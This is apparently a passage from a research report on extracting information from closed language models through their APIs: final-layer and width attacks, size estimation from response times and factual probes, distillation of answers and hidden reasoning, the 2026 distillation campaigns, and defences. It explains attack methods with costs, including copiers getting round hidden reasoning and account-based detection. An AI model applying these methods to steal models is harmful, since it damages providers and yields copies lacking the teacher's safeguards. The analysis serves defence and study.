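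The same procedure takes *h*² + *h* queries in general, or about 16.8 million for a width of 4,096. If the score matrix has a low rank *r*, as it does in most real models, the number of queries grows only as *r* times *h*. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that slightly inaccurate outputs still allow approximate recovery, under some conditions on the parameters.

If a ReLU network follows the head, an attacker can even remove the nonlinearity by sending a sequence and then the same sequence with every number negated. The attention weights stay the same because the signs cancel in the scores. Since ReLU(*u*) − ReLU(−*u*) = *u*, subtracting the two outputs removes the ReLU and leaves an ordinary attention problem. Recovering the ReLU network itself requires a separate algorithm.

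Real models have many heads per layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that an attacker can't always distinguish them through queries. If two heads have identical score matrices, only the sum of their vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026) merge such heads in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* and prove that an attacker can then recover all of them. Their method repeats one token a varying number of times and separates the heads by how the output changes. It takes 4*kh*² − 2*k* + 1 queries for *k* heads and, under extra conditions, extends to a one-layer transformer with a ReLU network.

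*Finite Probes Suffice*, a third paper from 2026, assumes still more access, with queries that return the layer's complete output at every token. If two multi-head layers agree in these outputs on every three-token input, they must agree on inputs of any length.

These are exact results about models far simpler than any on sale. An API customer can't send arbitrary vectors, let alone the negative of a token, and sees only the output after dozens of layers. Precision is another problem. Kim and Kim recovered every head in their main tests, including eight heads at width 128, but they used outputs accurate to 180 digits. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with two heads at width 3, in one of 100 with four heads, and in none with four heads at width 8. Some of OpenAI's models appear to compute logits to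 only two or three digits. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that their work has no immediate implications.

The theory is advancing quickly. Kim and Kim solved the multi-head problem in the same year that Bhattamishra and colleagues left it open. But better algorithms would not give customers the access these proofs assume.

### What a rival could do with the layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the final layer, but they suggested that it might improve other attacks, or that changes in it might reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. Most of the uses researchers have proposed involve identifying models, which doesn't help a rival build one.

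The subspace of possible logits differs from model to model, so it works as a signature. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues tested different versions of open models and showed that the signature can identify with high accuracy which model produced an output. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers it as a way for customers to check whether a provider has secretly switched models. A rival could also use the signature to track what kinds of update a competitor makes. A new hidden prompt changes the answers but not the subspace, while retraining the final layer usually changes both.

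Anyone who has extracted the subspace can also fake outputs that lie in it. Outputs that lie on the ellipsoid are much harder to fake because the ellipsoid is so hard to extract. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared outputs from four open models with each model's ellipsoid. The outputs were always closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, and the test also distinguished the final version of one model from the version just before it. They propose that providers could give their ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether a model had produced a harmful output.

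A signature could also help someone who has been offered stolen weights check whether they are genuine. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order in which a model ranks its tokens is enough for this test. Constructing a different final layer that allows the same set of rankings is NP-hard. One additional training step on a small model also changed the signature so much that none of the complete rankings tested were still possible.

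However, this test needs long rankings. In one experiment, distinguishing the base version of an 8-billion-parameter open model from its instruction-trained version took the top 2,481 tokens, while OpenAI's API returned only the top five at the start of 2024. An API that returned complete rankings would also let customers recover an approximate copy of the final layer without seeing any probabilities. Limiting the length of the rankings prevents this.

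Customers can often identify a model without any of this information. *KBF* (2026) uses only the model's text, comparing its answers to factual questions at the edge of what a model knows with those of a reference model. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 model substitutions tested, with no false alarms. It also found that 7 of 28 unofficial resellers' services were inconsistent with the models they were supposed to provide.

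## What queries still reveal after providers restricted their APIs

The 2024 attack on a model's width and final layer depended on logit bias. A provider can switch that feature off, but honest customers then lose it too. Even then, customers who see one logprob per token can estimate a model's width, and those who see only text can estimate its size. Both estimates are much rougher than the widths that the 2024 attack measured.

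### The price of each defence

Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that customers use it to keep a model's output in a required format and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would also stop the attack and let customers keep some of these uses.

A provider could also forbid customers to combine logit bias with logprobs. OpenAI made a similar rule in 2023, when it stopped giving customers logprobs for the tokens of their own prompts. Most customers would probably lose little from this ban, but the attack would still work, because logit bias alone reveals the logits. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost ten times as much.

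Adding random noise to the logits would blur the pattern the attack looks for, but it could also make the model less useful. Providers could instead end the model with two matrices and a nonlinear step between them. This hides the width only if the vector between the matrices is longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix would then have more than 10 billion entries, compared with 410 million for an ordinary final layer of width 4,096. The extra computation would make every token more expensive to process.

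A provider can pad a model's apparent width with almost no effect on users. After training, it adds extra columns to the final layer and feeds them random numbers, scaled so that they barely affect the predictions but still look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. The attack still runs but returns the wrong width. Because padding is possible, an outsider who later measures a width of 8,192 can't tell whether the provider has padded it. OpenAI removed that doubt for the five models in the 2024 attack by confirming the results.

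The remaining proposals involve monitoring customers' queries. The attack needs at least *h* logits for each prompt, so a provider could cap the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. But a cap based on *h*, the model's width, would reveal it, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. To prevent that, the provider would have to pool records of all customers' queries, which is a privacy risk. Software that detects suspicious patterns of queries would not restrict honest customers, but attackers have often found ways around such detectors.

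### Which settings remain

In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported logprobs, which comes closest to the rule against combining the two settings. Google also changed its API, but Carlini and colleagues say only that both companies' measures resemble the ones the researchers had proposed. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it had nothing to withdraw.

The change did not block the slower attack, which uses only logit bias. That attack would take about 62 million queries to measure a width of 4,096, compared with 4.2 million for the faster one. This explains why Finlayson and colleagues could report, in a 2025 paper that uses prices from that September, that two of OpenAI's interfaces still let customers find the logprob of any token. They added that OpenAI was the only major provider to offer logprobs, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds.

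In July 2026, by contrast, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most providers return one logprob for each token the model produces and no longer offer logit bias. The two descriptions partly concern different models. Finlayson and colleagues priced their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on babbage-002, which OpenAI has since shut down.

The assumption that APIs return even one logprob per token may be too generous for newer models, and Ellis and colleagues give no survey of providers to support it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that GPT-5 models reject requests for logprobs with the message that reasoning models don't support them. OpenAI's current reference page uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its sample request but warns generally about differences between models, so it is unclear whether Astra accepts either setting. The 2025 remark implies that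 neither Google nor Anthropic offered logprobs then, though either could have changed this since.

To avoid overstating the query baseline, a developer should assume that rivals get text and response times, and count logprobs only where a model's documentation confirms that the API returns them.

### Width from one logprob at a time

When an API returns one logprob per token, an attack called NightVision can estimate the model's width. Ellis and colleagues designed it to work without logit bias, which had let customers push a chosen token to the top. The attack still needs a table of logprobs with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. A cell gets a value only when the model happens to pick that token after that prompt, and most of the vocabulary almost never comes up after an ordinary prompt.

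The customer therefore needs prompts that almost any token could follow. The best ones are strings that probably never appeared in the model's training data. NightVision finds 20,000 of them automatically. It generates five-character strings from sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, looks for those after which even the most likely token has a low probability, and changes one character at a time to lower that probability further.

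It also sets the temperature to 2, the highest value most APIs allow. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a high value evens out the probabilities. After one good prompt, the 100 most likely tokens accounted for 68% of the probability at the normal setting and 14% at temperature 2. After a poor prompt, they still accounted for 34% at temperature 2.

The customer then sends each prompt up to a million times. Many cells still stay empty, so NightVision repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of empty cells until no empty cells remain. Suppose prompts 1 and 3 have both produced the tokens A, B and C, but prompt 2 has produced only A. Deleting the row for prompt 2 leaves a full table with two rows and three columns, whereas keeping it would leave only the column for A. The method works only if the number of remaining columns is greater than the model's width.

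As in the 2024 attack, the number of independent dimensions in this table indicates the model's width. In 2024 the singular values dropped sharply at the width, but here they decline gradually into the rounding noise. NightVision squares them and applies the arctangent function, which compresses the large values to just below π/2 and barely changes the small ones. The resulting curve starts flat and bends where the real dimensions end and the noise begins. The algorithm selects a range around the bend, finds the point where the curve bends most sharply, and rounds up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the range was 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest bend was within a few dimensions of the true width.

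Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths of up to 4,096. The estimated widths were off by 23% on average. Twelve were within 10%, including four that were exactly right. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, were on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, even a million samples per prompt were too few. The bracket ended at 3,077, so the estimate had to fall well short of the true width of 4,096.

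Attacking the median target took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. At roughly 40 tokens per query, that is ten billion queries, or nearly four months of traffic at 1,000 queries a second, which a provider would be very unlikely to miss.

Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack to get within 30% of a model's true width. But they compare it with the version of that attack that rebuilds a model's complete outputs from one logprob per query. The version that measures only the width, using five logprobs per query, would take about 140 million tokens by the same count for a width of 4,096. NightVision needs about 3,000 times as many for a model like OLMo 3 7B. Publishing a model's exact width therefore adds much more to what queries reveal in late 2026 than it would have in early 2024.

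### Depth and size from response times

NightVision estimates depth from the time a model takes to respond. Before it can produce a token, the model has to process the whole prompt, and in every layer the attention step compares tokens with one another. For long prompts, this makes the time grow with the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues write it as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · h + α,

where *T* is the response time, *L* the number of layers, *ℓ* the length of the prompt and *h* the width. They fit the constants α and β to open models with known shapes, time the target on prompts of many lengths, and solve for *L*. If the target has the same width as a 32-layer reference model but its response time rises 1.5 times as steeply with ℓ², it should have 48 layers. About 10 million tokens are enough for this step.

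Timing gives only the product of depth and width, so a customer has to divide by an estimate of the width to get the depth. If the width estimate is 20% too low, the depth comes out 25% too high. If the API returns no logprobs, the customer learns only the product.

The parameter count follows from a formula for models built like Llama. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, and leaving out a negligible term, it is

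P ≈ 2Vh + 13Lh²,

where *V* is the vocabulary size. The first part covers the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and the second covers the layers. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which gives the correct total of 8.03 billion.

These proportions don't suit a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936, for which the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters. That is close to the 3.4 billion parameters the model uses for each token but far below its total of 30.5 billion. In the tests, NightVision took a model's proportions from a registry where it could, but closed models aren't listed in one.

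With the correct width supplied, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters. For smaller models the error was often over 100%, because attention takes up less of the response time. In another test, on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, NightVision used its own width estimates. The average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. (Depth probably looks better here, despite the cruder widths, because the two averages cover different models.)

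A commercial service would be a harder target. Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves and knew how the software and hardware behaved. They transferred the calibration from one Nvidia chip to another with an average error of about 50%, but this required timings from several models on both chips. They did not test the method in varied serving environments. The Qwen 3.5 models, in which some layers use a form of attention that takes less compute, also needed a separate calibration, and an outsider may not know whether a closed model has such layers.

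### Size from obscure facts

A model's text output alone also gives information about its size, because the model has to store the facts it can recall. It can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out a sum. Earlier research put this storage at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this link to estimate a model's size from its score on 1,400 factual questions. Many ask when a journal, bridge or town was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. The questions fall into seven levels of obscurity, depending on which of six reference models can answer them.

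Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between models. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. This is wider than the uncertainty of an older approach, which infers size from a model's price and speed, to within a factor of two or more.

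The score also tracks a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count better than it tracks the number of parameters used for each token, which makes it a useful complement to response times.

Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the largest model used for calibration, and only two calibration points lie above a trillion parameters.

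Refusals also distort the size estimates, because a refusal scores zero. A model that refuses another 10% of the questions, all of which it could have answered, appears about four times smaller. When the models answer without reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals in Opus 4.8 and treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

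The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated GPT-5.5's size at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. First, the scoring deducted points for wrong answers, and the paper said that a model's score at any level of obscurity could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and flattened the calibration line, so high scores translated into very large size estimates. Second, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimates for the best closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

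Li accepted the criticism in a reply to the post. Changing the scoring rule and the set of calibration models moved the estimate for GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes the penalty and 89 flawed questions and reports intervals, but these reflect only the scatter of the calibration models. Other scoring rules still shift individual estimates by a factor of two or three, depending on the developer.

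### Minimum size from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) seeks only a lower bound on a model's size. It uses 37 texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Larger models have memorised more of these texts. Nikolić takes 100 random fragments from each text at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and asks the model for the next word. Nikolić also tests four obscure recent texts to measure how well the model guesses words in general. The test takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens.

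Nikolić condenses the resulting 444 accuracy figures into the single score that best separates the models, then fits a curve relating this score to size, using 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, its predicted size was always within a factor of two of its true size, so halving the estimate gives a plausible minimum. A separate test checks whether the target consistently beats a known dense model across the texts, which would suggest that the target is larger. Nikolić reports the higher of the two minimums.

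These minimums ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size and held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models tested, but they aren't guaranteed. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't perform like a dense model with more parameters than its own total, but the estimate for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, was 302 billion before halving. In the comparisons between dense models, about one in ten "larger" verdicts was wrong.

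Four closed models show how far apart the two text-only methods are:

| Model | Li's estimate (90% interval) | Nikolić's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (503 billion to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion to 2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |

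The figures are compatible only because the ranges are so wide. The identical minimums for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 can't show that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger, although Nikolić reads them as a sign of this. They are lower bounds, and both models could be many times larger than 111 billion parameters.

The two methods also disagree about Claude Haiku. Between versions 3.5 and 4.5, Nikolić's minimum rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, but the score on Li's questions falls from 54.3% to 47.1%, which would mean a model about a third of the size. The more likely explanation for the lower score is that the newer version refuses more often. Nikolić's test works only if the customer can turn off the model's reasoning, so it couldn't cover Google's Gemini Pro models.

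### Shared mistakes

Answers to obscure questions can also suggest whether two models share a base. Separately trained models rarely invent the same wrong answer, so Li measures how often two models' answers match on questions both get wrong. The median match rate for pairs from different companies is zero. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 matched on 89% of these questions, and Anthropic had described 4.1 as an update made by further training. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate was below 10%, which suggests that OpenAI either trained new models from scratch or substantially changed the old ones.

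These verdicts rest on small samples, with only nine shared errors for the two Opus models. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 also matched on 38% of 21 questions, so a match doesn't prove a common origin. Still, a rival could use this test to roughly estimate how often a competitor retrains its models, even if the competitor restricts logprobs.

### The architectural baseline in late 2026

The costs of the logit-bias attacks below apply to a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. These attacks work only on models that still accept logit biases.

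| Fact | Access needed | Cheapest known query route | Cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Logit bias | Search for the bias that changes the model's choice of token (Carlini and colleagues) | About 62 million queries | Close to exact in principle |
| Width | One logprob per token | NightVision (Ellis and colleagues) | About 400 billion tokens | 23% on average, on open models of up to 30 billion parameters |
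| Depth | Response times and a width estimate | NightVision | 10 million tokens, plus the cost of the width | About 53% on average above 3 billion parameters, given the correct width |
| Parameter count | Text | Obscure facts (Li) | 1,400 short questions | A factor of about 3 either way, and more above a trillion parameters |
| Minimum parameter count | Text, with reasoning off | Famous texts (Nikolić) | 123,000 prompts | Held for 16 of 16 mixture-of-experts models, at 11% to 86% of the true size |
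| Final layer, up to an unknown matrix | Logit bias | The same search over the whole vocabulary | About 1.5 billion queries | Small in principle, but untested by this route |
| Common base with another model | Text | Matching wrong answers (Li) | 400 obscure questions per model | Unknown for closed models |

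## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its answers

Customers still get the model's answers, whatever settings a provider removes from its API. Distillation needs only those answers to train another model, and it sets most of the baseline for how much capability an attacker can copy through queries.

### How the training works

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. The student usually starts as an existing model that can already read and write. The rival sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves each response with its prompt, and trains the student to predict the responses one token at a time. For a prompt *q* and a response made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training tries to reduce

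loss = −Σ log p(y_t | q, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gives a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 50% adds only 0.7. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the loss.

This calculation doesn't use the teacher's weights or architecture. The student's width, depth and vocabulary can differ from the teacher's, and the rival never needs to know what the teacher's are.

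"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to all the possible outputs. If the teacher gives "happy" 60% and "glad" 35%, the student learns both figures, whereas a text answer shows only the word the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, points out in the newsletter Interconnects that customers can't do this through an API, because APIs don't return the necessary information. In early 2024 a customer could have used logit bias to rebuild the probabilities, but this would have taken about 25,000 queries per token, making it impractical for gathering training data.

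A teacher can also supply tasks and grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that made its model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Lambert notes that the student itself has to generate these attempts, and that this takes most of the computing power. A rival with access to a strong teacher therefore still has to supply that computing power.

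### Why worked reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24. A bare answer gives the student only "408" to imitate, and the student can do little more than memorise it. A worked answer (17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408) breaks the problem into small steps that recur in many other problems. The student also learns to write out its own working, which lets it use more computation on each problem.

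The difference is large in experiments. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained three small student models on a teacher model's full reasoning, on its answers alone, and on reasoning rewritten to be less useful for training. They then tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Student | Full reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Bare answers |
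|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Part of this gap probably arises because training on bare answers made the students worse at maths. They learn to skip the working, and small models do badly at these problems without it. The table shows that bare answers are poor training material for maths, but it doesn't show that the students' scores in the first column come entirely from what full reasoning taught them.

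In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found a similar drop with a larger student and also tested other skills. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts covering maths, code and general instructions. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the full responses solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems. When it was trained on responses with the working removed, it solved 31.4%, but its coding score didn't fall. Jiang suggests this is because a program already contains the reasoning behind it. The student may also have been good at coding to begin with. None of the ten experiments measured the student before training, so the results can be used to compare defences but not to show how much the student gained from the teacher.

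*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) reports a student model's scores before and after training on reasoning collected with 10,000 prompts. Its score rose from 71.0% to 75.8% on a competition maths test, from 2.2% to 13.3% on the harder 2025 AIME exam, and from 15.8% to 19.0% on a coding test. These are useful gains for little money. Jiang puts the cost of a few thousand API queries at tens of dollars.

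### More data does not always help

In the October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that more queries did not reliably make a student more accurate. They tested four extraction methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries each. Accuracy stayed roughly level for the simplest method, which trains directly on the teacher's responses, rose slightly for one of the others and fell for the remaining two. The simplest method's student also resembled the teacher much less closely with 10,000 queries than with 100.

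More elaborate training didn't reliably help either. With 1,000 queries, LoRD and GAD, two methods that go beyond direct imitation, averaged 57.4% and 55.8% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for the simplest method.

A well-funded company might do better than these results, because it would adjust its training procedure to the size of its dataset, while Liu and colleagues kept each method's procedure the same at every budget. But Lambert reports a similar difficulty in practice. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse, and Lambert calls working out how to use such data a research problem in itself.

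The other reason for caution is that ten thousand queries is very few compared with the number used in the campaigns that American companies and agencies described in 2026.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. The companies mainly targeted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and software tool use. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month.

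Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven companies and gave much larger figures.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days in July |
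| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named without a count |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a count |

Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest it has measured and says that Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the later one, so the two figures can't be added.

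An exchange also doesn't always produce a new training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot had Claude answer some requests from Moonshot's customers and saved at least some of the results. All these counts come from the company making the accusation, a caveat SCSP raises about the earlier ones.

US government agencies made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

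Some of the advisory's details are wrong, or at least misdated. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

### How much the copying has contributed

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and say that it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a US official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

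In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the state-owned newspaper Global Times quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson who calls the US allegations about distillation groundless and describes distillation as a common, neutral technique. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At talks that month, AsiaOne reports, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

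Lambert made one of the few numerical estimates of how much distillation helps, using Anthropic's February figures. Lambert estimated that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model but did not consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success.

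The September figures weaken part of this argument. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total, so its use of Claude no longer looks like a small experiment. By Lambert's own conversion, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Many of those exchanges may have been short or useless for training.

Lambert's other points don't depend on the numbers. Distillation helps most where a company lacks its own way to train a skill. It can substitute for computing power the company can't buy, but not for the student model's own practice in reinforcement learning.

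Benchmark scores offer a rough check on the claim that distillation is the main cause. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns only from late 2024, so unless there were earlier ones they don't mention, much of the narrowing probably had other causes. The gap also widened after January 2025, while the alleged copying continued.

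According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. K3 scores 158 on the index and Fable 5 scores 163, but these scores can't show how much distillation helped, because the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmarks can't separate a company's own progress from gains through distillation.

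Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Its September report gives no figures for this, so outsiders can't compare those gains with the modest ones in published experiments. If the agencies' counts of exchanges are right, they are good evidence of effort, but they don't show how much the student improved. "One factor among several" fits the public evidence better than "the core", though its importance probably varies a good deal between companies and skills.

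### Hiding the reasoning and other defences

Providers have tried to keep worked reasoning from customers because it is so valuable. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning. Lambert suspects that Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning for the same reason.

Jiang's results suggest that hiding a model's reasoning can protect its mathematical ability but may do little to protect its coding ability. Rivals have also tried to extract the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all managed to collect reasoning from Claude. A developer who assumes that rivals see only summaries would therefore set the query baseline too low.

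Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but rewrites it to make it bad training material. Ma and colleagues' rewriting harmed student models nearly as much as removing the reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports a method that weakens students of up to 32 billion parameters while keeping the information in the reasoning.

Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't have this effect. When Jiang had a second model reword the teacher's responses as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4% in maths, slightly more than without the defence. This is probably because Ma and colleagues optimised their rewriting instructions to harm students, while Jiang's paraphraser only had to keep the answer correct. Even the optimised method had a smaller effect in the October benchmark, modestly reducing performance across several extraction methods.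 That benchmark averaged six tasks, some of which need little written working.

Hartman and Choraria (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that a copier may also detect altered reasoning, because it differs statistically from ordinary reasoning, and can then filter it out or ask again. Their alternative defence uses a published interpretability finding that some sentences in a model's reasoning, called "thought anchors", strongly influence its output. They remove anchors whose content appears elsewhere in the reasoning. Customers can still follow the argument, but a model trained on the reasoning learns less from it.

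The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Jiang's experiments suggest that the simplest version, inserting wrong answers, would not help much. Replacing 30% of the responses with plausible but incorrect ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 and barely changed its maths and coding scores. The provider also has to identify copiers correctly, or honest customers will get the bad answers.

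People who query a model to copy it are difficult to identify from their prompts. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors recognised a method that generates prompts from templates and follow-up questions, but mostly failed to distinguish ordinary-looking prompts from honest use. Anthropic can also look for links between accounts.

Providers could instead try to prove afterwards that a rival copied their model. They can hide a statistical pattern in their model's answers and look for it in the suspected student model, but Liu and colleagues found that training often removed these patterns. A test that compares the behaviour of two finished models also failed to reliably rank real students above unrelated models. Partly for this reason, nobody outside Alibaba can work out from a Qwen model how much of its ability came from Claude.

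A strong defence may just lead a copier to target another model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The baseline for a capability therefore depends on every comparable model on the market, including competitors' less protected ones.

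### What a distilled copy lacks

A student that answers exactly like its teacher still has its own weights and internal features. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the teacher's hidden vectors had 8,192 entries and the student's had 4,096, so a feature direction from the teacher wouldn't fit the student's activations. The student may well have features for the same concepts, but training on text doesn't require it to arrange them in the same way. Someone who studies the student's internals would need other evidence to show that the teacher works similarly.

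The student's abilities are also uneven. AsiaOne notes that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. One student in the October benchmark had the highest score of the six on school maths (86%) but the lowest on a broad test of knowledge (35%). The teacher's safeguards against misuse don't transfer to the student. Anthropic says that improvements in reasoning carry over to other areas and can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cybersecurity capabilities, even when the training data contains little on those subjects.

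Finally, the answers don't reveal how the developer trained the teacher, including what data it used, how it designed the rewards for reinforcement learning and which experiments failed. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own research on training and model architecture, according to Anthropic, but that didn't give it Anthropic's methods. A company that depends on distillation has to collect new answers whenever the teacher improves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

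## How access to explanations makes a model easier to copy

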